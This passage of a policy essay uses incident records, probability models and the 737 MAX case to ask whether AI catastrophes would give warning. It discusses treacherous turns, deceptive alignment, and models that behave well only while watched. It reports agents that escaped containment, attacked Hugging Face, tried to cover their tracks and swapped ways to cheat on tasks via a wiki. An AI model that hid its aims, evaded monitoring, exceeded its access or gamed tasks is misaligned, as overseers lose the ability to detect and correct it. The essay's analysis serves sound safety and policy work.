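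In the second case, about 50,000 contractors who rated and tested Claude had around 133 million exchanges with it between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters that block help with biological weapons and stopped the system from recording the exchanges they would have flagged. The reporting rate for those eleven months was zero, so the absence of alarms was not evidence that no one had sought such help.

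Anthropic then searched the transcripts with another of its models, which flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the 62 and 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the search would have caught 90% of serious misuse, which is a guess, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one seriously harmful exchange in 40 million. But exchanges by the same person are not independent, and one determined person could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If we count people instead of exchanges, the upper limit is about one contractor in 15,000.

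The search made the record much more informative but covered only a gap that Anthropic had already found. The company concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and changed its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review but had not.

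## Judging whether a catastrophe could come without earlier warning

The contractors' chats with Claude raised no alarms because Anthropic had switched off the filters that would have flagged them. A record can also be empty because nothing reportable happened, even though a catastrophe was coming, and better reporting would not help then.

People who study AI risk use the term *warning shot* for an event that reveals a serious danger without doing catastrophic damage. They have long disagreed about whether to expect one before an AI catastrophe. Some think the first system able to cause the worst disasters will also be able to hide that ability until it acts. Others expect weaker systems to fail first, in clumsy, visible ways.

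### Where the trail could be missing

There are at least six ways for a catastrophe to arrive without a usable trail of reports:

| What happens | Do precursors occur? | Who could notice them? |
|---|---|---|
| An ability crosses a threshold, and the first serious failure is the catastrophe | Few, and they look harmless | People who test the ability |
| A system behaves well until it can succeed | Perhaps only small slips | The developer, if anyone |
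| People plot in secret | Yes | The plotters, and perhaps the company whose AI they use |
| Failures stay inside one company | Yes | That company's staff |
| Harm builds up without any single large event | Many small harms | Whoever keeps long-run statistics |
| Events move faster than reporting | Yes | Everyone, but too late |

Natural gas burns only when it makes up roughly 5% to 15% of the air. A landlord's building could have leaks that reached 2%, 3% and 4% without a flame, and then one that reached 5%, ignited and destroyed a kitchen. The building's fire records would have been empty until that day, but gas readings would have shown the danger earlier.

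An AI system's ability to help with a weapon could also have a threshold. Suppose (with invented numbers) that making the weapon takes ten steps, and that an amateur with a chatbot's help has a 50% chance of getting through each one. The chance of completing all ten is about one in 1,000. If a better model raises the chance at each step to 90%, the chance of completing all ten rises to about one in three. Less than doubling the chance of success at each step has made the whole attempt over 350 times as likely to succeed. The earlier failed attempts would be precursors, but the people who made them would not report them.

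A system might also behave well to hide its aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system with aims of its own cooperates while it is weak and stops once nobody can prevent it from getting what it wants. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a related possibility, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model in training behaves as its developers want because it has worked out that they would otherwise change it. Incident reports would include no failed attempts by such a system, because it would not try until it expected to succeed.

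People who plan to use AI for an attack, or to seize power, would hide their preparations too. AI could make this easier by doing work that once required accomplices. If each accomplice had a 2% chance of talking (another invented figure), the chance that nobody talks would be 13% with 100 accomplices and 90% with five. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), however, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks it would be very hard for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, and that governments would respond strongly to the possibility.

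Some precursors never leave the company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver of the July attack was a research model used only inside the company, so no customer could have noticed it misbehaving beforehand. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that OpenAI did not have to publish as much detail as it did. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own internal networks. The outside investigators did not evaluate that attack because it fell outside the period covered by the data OpenAI gave them, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. The public therefore has only OpenAI's own account of that attack.

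Other harms never produce a large event. If fraudsters using AI took $1,000 from each of a million people, the total would reach the $1 billion that frontier AI laws treat as catastrophic, but each theft would look ordinary. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" AI catastrophe, such as a takeover, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take up her distinction. They doubt that accumulating harms would threaten human existence but consider them extremely serious, and more important than a takeover if AI develops as other technologies have. In a separate discussion of what pushes companies towards safety, they note that investigators can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash,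 while researchers still dispute what social media has done to its users. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media. Where harm builds up as it may have done with social media, there could be many reports but no agreement on how much harm they show overall.

Finally, a clear precursor may come too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, warns in his essay *AGI Ruin* that events need not happen slowly enough to make reacting easy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers (his essay is reported in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). In the merged public databases, the median incident's recorded date was 117 days after the harm began. If Amodei's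 lower figure of six months is right, a delay that long would take up almost two-thirds of the time.

### Reasons to expect no warning

Crash tests are a fairly good guide to what would happen to a car on the road. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gives four reasons why good test results could be much more misleading for AI. These reasons also apply to incident records.

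He calls one of them the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while the authorities were catching his rivals using drugs. Investigators later found that he had run a sophisticated doping operation. If a company changes how it trains a model and then sees fewer incidents of deception, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught.

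Karnofsky's King Lear problem is that an AI system may behave well only while people can still modify it or shut it down, as Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave up the throne. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel engines to run their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators found this out by testing cars on the road and by studying the device that produced the false readings. Neither check would be easy with AI. Nobody can safely give a system a real chance to take control of the world as a test, and researchers can't yet read a model's inner workings well enough to rule out this kind of deception.

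His other two reasons concern systems that don't exist yet. He compares studying today's AI to studying human medicine using only mice, and he compares preparing for AI far more capable than people to preparing for contact with extraterrestrials. Incident reports have the same limitation, since they can cover only systems that already exist.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it at the last moment. Any warning would have to come from a much less capable system, and people would probably draw the wrong lesson from it. For instance, if a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the real danger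 was AI in the wrong hands, and that they had to build better AI to defend against pandemics.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the warning signs to be easy to dismiss. They write that an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. By August 2025 models had tried to escape in laboratory tests, but only occasionally and in contrived situations. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that each slightly more serious attempt would seem like old news.

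People may take a warning seriously and still not know what to fix. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaking coolant line in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. They could do this because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

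A catastrophe could come without warning even if AI systems' abilities improved gradually. To take control, a system would need to be good at overpowering people, hiding its intentions, and judging whether an attempt would succeed. If it became good at hiding and judging first, it would not make an attempt until one was likely to work. Mutinous sailors similarly say nothing while they are few, so a captain may hear of no failed mutinies before a successful one.

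These arguments are strongest for a takeover by a very capable system. They are much weaker for a catastrophe that kills 50 people or costs $1 billion, because a system could cause one without being good at hiding or planning. A careless agent with access to a power company's computers might do so, and careless agents make many smaller mistakes.

### Reasons to expect clumsy failures first

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI systems could well disempower humanity, and that there may never be a "fire alarm" that convinces everyone. But he disagrees about how much people can learn beforehand. He writes that the world may have only one chance to align a sufficiently powerful system, but that researchers can still learn from experiments and failures with weaker ones. For instance, they could study models that deceive their developers before any model could do great damage that way.

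He also doubts that a system could hide its abilities for long. Developers train models to do impressive things, and the training process changes any model that holds back. So before a system could design an exotic weapon, earlier systems should have done something slightly less impressive, and outsiders would see the abilities coming. This is a good answer to the idea of a hidden threshold, but only a partial one to a treacherous turn, because a system could show everything it can do and still conceal its aims.

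*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons why a catastrophe without warning, an idea it associates with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, now looks less likely. First, AI companies often retrain and replace their models, so a model that expects this to happen before it is strong enough to take control may make a desperate attempt early. Second, AI abilities are uneven, and a system that is excellent at hacking may be poor at judging its chances of success. Third, progress may be slow or stall, which would leave more time for partial failures.

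Pessimists reply to the point about replacement that a model loses little by waiting if the next one is likely to have similar aims, perhaps because the company built it by further training the current model. Copies of one model might also easily coordinate to wait. But nobody knows whether models that share a design would have the same hidden aims, particularly if companies train them for different tasks.

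A strategy of waiting would also have to work almost perfectly. If a deceptive model handled a million sessions, with the same small chance in each of misjudging the situation and revealing itself, that chance would have to be below about one in 20 million for the model to have a 95% chance of never slipping. At one in a million, there is a 63% chance of at least one slip. Someone would still have to recognise the slip, and a single strange session would probably look like an ordinary bug.

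Narayanan and Kapoor base their optimism on how organisations adopt technology. They argue that a system has to perform reliably where mistakes matter less before anyone lets it make important decisions. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They therefore expect bad systems to fail early, while the harm they can do is still small.

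This argument is persuasive for a system that misunderstands its instructions, since such a system has no reason to behave better while being tested, but it does not cover a system that can tell it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that as an engineering problem, and note that developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on defences outside the model. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question.

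Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that deceptive alignment has a less than 1% chance of emerging by default in transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely a system is to have hidden aims, and incident reports can't settle that if such a system would cause no incidents.

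### What the 2026 incidents support

The agent incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far that weaker systems fail visibly. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate attacked a real company, Hugging Face, and left tens of thousands of messages, but caused no catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, said that the model knew it should not attack Hugging Face. The agents also looked for ways to cover their tracks, according to *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, a summary of a New York Times analysis on the Greek news site Enikos. They failed to stay hidden. This is roughly what Christiano and the Effective Altruism Forum essay would lead us to expect.

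The incidents are much weaker evidence that a more capable system would show warning signs before it caused a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares also expected weak systems to misbehave where people could see it, so such incidents don't help much in choosing between their view and Christiano's. A system that was hiding its intentions and waiting for a chance to act would not appear in the incident reports. Researchers have found that some leading models can recognise when someone is testing them and sometimes conceal what they are doing.

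Some precursors have also come to light late. In September, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had been using an obscure German wiki as a message board since May. They found about 18,000 messages, including some in which the agents discussed how to cheat on their tasks, CBS News reports. This was a precursor of the July attack in a fairly strict sense, since agents of the same company were evading controls to share ways of cheating. It began about two months before the attack and became public about two months after it. One of the researchers, Sydney von Arx, thinks there may be other such cases, according to Enikos.

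This sequence is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that bad systems would fail early and get redesigned. The agents did fail early, but that did not lead to a fix that prevented the July attack. Their argument is also about systems that customers adopt step by step, whereas OpenAI was running the July agents in its own tests, before any customer could have tried them.

Commentators disagree about what the attack showed. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, presents the year's incidents as evidence that people are losing control of AI agents. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for accidents that complex systems make almost inevitable. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) says that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents,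 which followed a logical path to an outside server. He blames the panic on commentators who repeated the industry's stories about how powerful its products are. He may be right about the panic, but even on his account the containment failed, so the attack was a precursor whatever the agents were trying to do.

### The race between a report and the catastrophe

Suppose that a certain kind of catastrophe would happen at some average rate, that precursors happen *k* times as often, and that people report a share *r* of the precursors. For every catastrophe there are then *rk* reported precursors on average. If they all arrive independently of one another, the chance that a report comes before the first catastrophe is

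*rk* ÷ (*rk* + 1)

If there are 300 precursors per catastrophe and 6% of them are reported, as in the median drug study, there are 18 reports per catastrophe. The chance that a report comes before the first catastrophe is then 18 in 19, or about 95%. With three precursors per catastrophe, there are only 0.18 reports per catastrophe, and the chance falls to about 15%.

| Precursors per catastrophe | 6% reported | 50% reported | All reported |
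|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 99% | over 99% |
| 30 | 64% | 94% | 97% |
| 3 | 15% | 60% | 75% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With three precursors per catastrophe, there is a 25% chance that the catastrophe comes before any of them, even if reporting is perfect. The calculation in the section on underreporting left out this possibility because it took the number of precursors as given and covered only the chance that the regulator would hear of one.

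The value of *k* depends on the conditional probability of catastrophe, which the nuclear regulator estimates with its event trees. If each precursor has a 1 in 300 chance of becoming a catastrophe, there will be about 300 precursors for each catastrophe. If the chance is 1 in 3, there will be about three. So we should expect fewer warnings from more dangerous kinds of precursor.

The 2026 incidents give a rough estimate of *k* for escapes by agents. Assuming 36 harmless escapes gave an upper limit of about 8% on the chance of catastrophe per escape, which means at least 12 escapes per catastrophe. If 6% of escapes are reported, the chance that a report comes before a catastrophe is at least 42%. If 50% are reported, it is at least 86%. These figures apply only to similar escapes by similar systems. *k* could be much lower for a model that hid its activity or copied itself elsewhere.

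Reports also have to arrive early enough to be useful. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes this as one test of a useful warning, asking whether the event would come before the window for an effective response closes. Suppose it takes a year after the first report to investigate, agree on a remedy and put it in place. If catastrophes would otherwise happen at a steady rate, the chance of getting through that year depends on the rate:

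| Precursors per catastrophe (6% reported) | Report comes first | Report comes at least a year ahead, if catastrophes average one in ten years | The same, if they average one a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 86% | 35% |
| 3 | 15% | 14% | 6% |

If the risk per year is low, a delay in dealing with a danger matters little, and the main problem is hearing about a precursor at all. If the risk is high, even a well-reported danger may turn into a catastrophe before anyone deals with it.

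A slow response to the first report is more dangerous if the risk is rising. If precursors and catastrophes become more frequent at the same rate, the chance that a report comes first stays the same, because it depends only on their ratio. But suppose that, when the first report arrives, the current rate implies about a 10% chance of a catastrophe over the next year. If the rate doubles every four months (an invented figure), the chance is about 29%. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* offers some evidence on how quickly people can respond. It describes exercises in April and June 2025 that simulated a loss-of-control emergency at an AI company. The exercises showed that monitoring and response mechanisms lagged well behind what current models could do.

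Like the earlier reporting formula, this calculation can fail when a single company decides whether to disclose. If there is a 6% chance that it discloses, a report comes first only about 6% of the time, even with 300 precursors per catastrophe.

The formula also works badly if an analyst averages over different routes to catastrophe. Suppose half the risk comes from careless agents, with 300 precursors per catastrophe, and half from a system that waits, with none. The average of 150 would give a 90% chance of a report before the catastrophe. But reports about careless agents would not reveal the waiting system, so the chance that a catastrophe follows a report of the same kind of problem is about 47%.

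### How much silence should change a belief

If no warning comes, people should worry less, but how much less depends on the probability *q* that a dangerous system would give no warning. If we assume for now that a safe system never gives a warning, then by Bayes' rule the absence of one multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by *q*.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9, and that a safe system would cause no warning incidents. If a dangerous system has a 10% chance of causing no warning incidents, then seeing none lowers the odds to 0.1 to 9, or a probability of about 1%. If that chance is 90%, the odds fall only to 0.9 to 9, or about 9%.

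| Chance that a dangerous system stays silent | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 47% |

If *q* is high, people who disagreed beforehand will still disagree after a long quiet period. Wheaton's estimate would fall from 1% to 0.9%, while someone who started at 50% would fall to 47%, and both would have taken the evidence into account.

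A lack of warnings can also be stronger evidence of safety for a developer than for a regulator. Suppose a dangerous system would have a 90% chance of doing something its developer noticed, and the developer would have a 10% chance of reporting it. If both initially think there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, a developer that has noticed nothing can lower its estimate to about 1%. A regulator that has received no report should lower its estimate only to about 9%, because it would have had only a 9% chance of hearing about a dangerous system.

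A longer silence isn't necessarily more reassuring. If a dangerous system might slip up at random each month, and *q* is 50% for one month, then *q* for ten months is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. That calculation doesn't work for a system that is waiting. Suppose that half of the dangerous systems are clumsy and will eventually reveal themselves, while the other half are patient and won't. Then *q* never falls below 50%, and if the regulator's estimate starts at 10%, no amount of silence could lower it below 5.3%.

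Retraining can also make a lack of visible misbehavior weaker evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 candidate models, of which ten are dangerous, and nine of those ten misbehave in ways it can see. If it discards the nine, one of the 91 models left is dangerous, or about 1%. If it instead retrains the nine until they stop misbehaving, and this fixes six but teaches three to hide their misbehavior, four of the 100 models are dangerous. None of the remaining models visibly misbehaves in either case, but under the second policy they are almost four times as likely to be dangerous.

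A safe system can also have incidents on its record, because ordinary software has bugs and an honest company with good monitoring will find some of them. Suppose a safe system would have a 50% chance of a spotless record, while a dangerous one that was careful to look good would have a 90% chance. A spotless record would then multiply the odds of danger by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and raise the regulator's estimate from 10% to 17%. Armstrong's unusually clean record could have prompted the same suspicion. A spotless record raises the odds of danger only if the dangerous system is better than a safe one at avoiding small mistakes, which may not be true of any current model.

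A clear warning would change beliefs far more than silence does. If *q* is 90% and the starting estimate is 10%, a warning has a 1% chance of coming and would raise the estimate to 100%, while silence has a 99% chance and would lower it to 9.1%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, is the original 10%, as it must be for any consistent set of beliefs. So someone who would become more worried after a warning must become at least slightly less worried when none comes.

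Few real warnings would be that conclusive. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, which brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. Their disagreement would have narrowed most if an evaluation had shown that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said this would raise their estimate of the chance of doom from 0.1% to 1%, so they were in effect treating the finding as about ten times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that wasn't. Someone who started at 10% and gave the finding the same weight would go to 53%.

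## Deciding when to act on the reports

In December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration had most of the information an incident reporting system can supply. It knew of a crash caused by a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX, and it had an estimate of how many more crashes to expect. The agency let the 737 MAX keep flying, and another one crashed in March 2019.

### The 737 MAX

On the evening of 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX left Denpasar for Jakarta with 182 passengers. A faulty sensor was misreading the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, so the captain's control column shook throughout the 96-minute flight, warning him of a stall that was not happening. Software called MCAS, which used the same sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain had no way of knowing about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the manuals and the training. He switched off the motor that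 tilts the horizontal part of the tail, adjusted the tail by hand and flew on to Jakarta.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces what became of the captain's warning. He wrote in the maintenance log that the speed and altitude instruments disagreed and that a warning light had come on. He left out the shaking control column and the switches he had used, and KNKT thinks he had not understood how the faults were connected. The engineer in Jakarta followed the procedure for disagreeing altitude readings, which could not have found the faulty sensor. The captain also sent the airline a safety report in the early hours, which its safety department acknowledged at about 8:30. By then another crew had taken off in the same aircraft and crashed into the Java Sea, at 6:31 according to the aviation site Code7700. All 189 people on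 board died.

Eight days later the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond when the tail motor runs by itself. On 3 December its staff estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet. They assumed that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and a 30-year life, and that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. Boeing was working on a fix, which the FAA expected by July 2019. These details come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, which strongly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA.

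In February the FAA's head of aviation safety described the Lion Air crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar false reading, killing 157 people. Between the two crashes Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAXs, bringing the fleet to 387.

Steve Dickson, who later ran the FAA, defended the decision not to ground the fleet in December. Aerospace America reported that he told a 2019 hearing the agency had believed its order to pilots was enough. He also said the FAA had not known the root cause, but he later wrote to the committee that it had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS's role.

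Even after the second crash, the FAA waited three days because officials wanted more detailed data and struggled to interpret the first raw files from the Ethiopian aircraft, according to AVweb. One engineer had estimated a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, but no manager had reviewed the estimate (The Week, *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*). If the engineer was right, the chance of a third crash during those three days was about 1.4%. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline*, 2022), after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, preliminary findings, 2020).

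### When acting pays

A simple rule for such decisions is to act when the expected harm averted is greater than the cost of acting:

chance of the harm × share of it the action prevents × size of the loss > cost of the action

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the landlord can fit gas alarms for $20,000, that they would prevent half of all explosions, and that an explosion would cost $10 million. The alarms would save more than they cost, on average, if the chance of an explosion during their lifetime is above 0.4%. In the earlier example, with 50 gas escapes a year, the chance was 0.5% in a single year, so the alarms would be worth fitting.

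As the possible loss grows, a lower probability and weaker evidence are enough to justify an action. The table assumes that the action costs $100 million and halves the risk, and that the regulator put the chance of the harm at 0.1% before any reports arrived. The last column shows how many times more likely the reports must be if the danger is real than if it isn't to justify the action.

| Possible loss | Act if the chance is above | Strength of evidence needed |
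|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 20% | 250 times |
| $10 billion | 2% | 20 times |
| $100 billion | 0.2% | 2 times |
| $1 trillion | 0.02% | None |

A few ambiguous reports might justify action in the third row, but the regulator would need near proof in the first. In the last row, he should act before any reports arrive, purely because his starting estimate is 0.1%. If he had started at 0.01%, he would not act without evidence, and he could not learn from any incident record which estimate was right. By the rule of three, ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1% would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

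The 737 MAX shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. If all 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. With about 400 aircraft flying from December to July, the chance of a crash before the fix would be roughly 2%. The later grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to a news report on the site of the Australian radio station 2LT. At that rate, seven months would have cost about $7 billion. American transport officials value a life saved at about $10 million, so the deaths in one crash would be a loss of about $2 billion. Adding $20 billion for the later grounding brings the loss to $22 billion, so a seven-month grounding that removed all the risk would have been worth its cost only if the chance of a crash was above 32%.

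By this rough calculation, the FAA's number did not justify grounding the fleet in December. If one pilot in ten would have failed, instead of one in 100, the chance of a crash would have been about 22%, still too low to justify grounding. Boeing's losses overstate the cost to everyone else, because they include compensation paid to airlines. Many people would also object to weighing passengers' lives against the losses of the manufacturer that caused the defect.

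Simulator training on MCAS was an alternative to grounding. If it had cost $100 million and halved the risk (both figures are guesses), it would have averted an expected loss of more than $200 million even on the FAA's optimistic estimate. But in January 2019, Boeing wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training material remained valid. The estimate should have led to cheaper steps than grounding, even without proof that a second crash was likely.

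Most warnings of rare events are false alarms, which makes costly responses harder to justify. In the earlier example of a monitor that searched a million agent sessions, about one flag in 1,100 was real. Suppose a real precursor has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a catastrophe costing $10 billion. The expected loss per flag is then about $91,000. That justifies ten minutes of someone's time, or stopping the one session, but not a $1 million shutdown of all the company's agents. After an independent second check, one flag in 13 was real, which raises the expected loss per flag to about $7.7 million. The shutdown would then be worth it, provided it prevented most of the harm.

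A false alarm also makes the next warning less effective. Suppose that every unnecessary shutdown makes staff or politicians 10% less likely to follow the next order. After seven such shutdowns, an order would have less than a 50% chance of taking effect. A regulator who applies the rule to each alarm separately will miss this effect, and should therefore keep the most disruptive responses for the best-supported warnings.

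### Triggers set in advance

The US transport department's inspector general reviewed how the FAA assesses risk after an accident and found that the process deliberately left a lot to engineers' judgement, according to the security news site HSToday. The inspector general recommended that the agency document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet, and the FAA agreed. Agreeing beforehand on a threshold for acting goes further, because people who don't yet know whose aircraft or AI model it will affect can't adjust it to get the answer they want.

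The simplest trigger is a single event. The World Health Organization requires notification of even one case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza, because the base rate is close to zero and waiting for more cases would give the disease time to spread. For other events, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must notify the organization if at least two answers are yes.

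Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that justify escalating an AI incident before anyone is hurt: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable without action, and nobody can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. The second condition is stricter than the decision rule, which allows action on a low probability if the loss is large enough. The 737 MAX in December 2018, at a probability of 2%, would not have met it. The condition suits an expensive response, but seems too strict for one that only requires a company to make a phone call.

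For harms that happen all the time, a regulator can instead act when a count exceeds a set limit, as banks do with fraud losses. Such limits can be specific. Gomez and colleagues describe the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, where the thresholds include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and losses of €100,000.

Where the limit sits decides how many real increases the regulator catches and how many false alarms he gets. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that he normally receives 100 reports a month, with only random variation:

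| Trigger | Chance of an alarm in an ordinary month | If harm rises by 15% | If harm rises by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 reports | 8% | 51% | over 99% |
| 130 reports | 0.2% | 9% | 96% |

The lower trigger produces a false alarm about once a year. The higher one almost never does, but it would usually need most of a year to detect a 15% rise. The lower trigger is better if an alarm means that an analyst spends a day reading reports, but the higher one is probably better if an alarm takes a product off the market.

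Triggers can also discourage reporting. If a company must stop testing agents after its third escape, it has a strong reason not to look hard for a third. The WHO's rule partly avoids this by requiring only notification and leaving any further response to be decided later, though countries still fear that reporting will hurt their trade and tourism. For AI, it would make sense to attach a light consequence to reporting, such as a conversation with officials within a day, and a heavier one to failing to report.

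Someone must then have the power to act. The Lion Air captain's report went to a department that could have grounded the aircraft if it had read the report in time. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that California pass AI incident reports to regulators who already have authority over the harm involved, and check for harms that no existing regulator covers. An AI agent breaking into another company's computers during a test could be one such harm, since no agency has a clear duty to stop the tests.

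### Whether to wait for observed harm

Policymakers disagree about how much evidence they need before restricting AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a strong case for restraint in regulating it. They argue that nobody can soundly estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no comparable past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate it from. If a regulator combines a guessed probability with an enormous loss, the decision rule can justify almost any restriction, as the last row of the table above shows.

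They add that restrictions can make the world less safe. For instance, keeping powerful models in the hands of a few companies creates single points of failure and leaves fewer people able to build defences. They prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them, because it is useful whether or not the worst fears are justified. They want governments to gather evidence and treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal, rather than do nothing until a disaster happens.

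Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the opposing case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence, but argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect new, diffuse or hidden harms, which are harder to document. AI companies also control much of the evidence. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and his co-authors warn that AI companies could do the same. So they want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

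In the California report on frontier AI, Bommasani and colleagues take a position between these. They decline to argue for or against any particular law, and note that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm. But they accept evidence other than observed harm, and argue that early choices are hard to undo, as with the early internet. That is a reason not to wait, since a safeguard may be easy to include in a system's design but much harder to add once millions of people depend on the system.

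Statistics support Casper and his co-authors on one point, that a lack of reported harm is weak evidence that AI is safe when most events go unreported, use is growing and companies replace their models every few months. Someone who says "there is no evidence of serious harm" has to show that such evidence would have reached them if the harm had occurred.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it is also a mistake to treat an upper limit as a forecast. An upper limit of three catastrophes a year doesn't mean we should expect three, so people who want restrictions because the risk might be high still need to argue that it is high, based on experiments, the way the systems work, or precursors.

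Whether waiting for precursors is reasonable depends on the type of failure. In the earlier calculation, if careless agents cause 300 precursors for every catastrophe and people report half of those precursors, at least one report comes before the first catastrophe 99% of the time. Waiting for reports can work in that case if someone can respond quickly. It does not work for a system that hides its intentions or an attack planned in secret, because few or no reports would come first.

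Incident counts also don't determine how to weigh the risk of such failures against the benefits of faster progress, so two people who accept the same data can still disagree about whether to act.

People who disagree about whether to restrict AI should still agree about collecting more evidence. Suppose a restriction would cost $1 billion and avert a loss of $50 billion if the danger is real, so it is worthwhile at any probability above 2%. A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% would oppose it, and a worried colleague who puts it at 10% would support it. A test that showed for certain whether the danger is real would be worth about $49 million to the sceptic, because it has a 0.1% chance of leading him to support the restriction, for a net gain of $49 billion. It would be worth $900 million to his colleague, because it has a 90% chance of saving the $1 billion cost of an unnecessary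 restriction. Both should therefore be willing to pay $49 million for it. Real tests are less certain and so worth less, but their value to both sides is why both recommend incident reporting while disagreeing about almost everything else.

### Making the reports more informative

Protecting those who report incidents raises the reporting rate. A company that admits a failure gets all the bad publicity, while the benefit goes mostly to others. This argument comes from a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage and others, quoted in a collection of readings by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues. The collection also quotes Kris Shrishak's proposal for a system of reporting AI near misses, modelled on aviation. Reports would be voluntary and confidential, the form would be short, and reporters would have limited immunity from fines. A trusted third party, separate from the regulator, would hold the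 database.

Wei and Heim explain that a single reporting system rarely works for both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer what they know. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers, and it can also impose penalties. An AI regulator could similarly require reports of severe events and protect people who volunteer reports of less severe ones.

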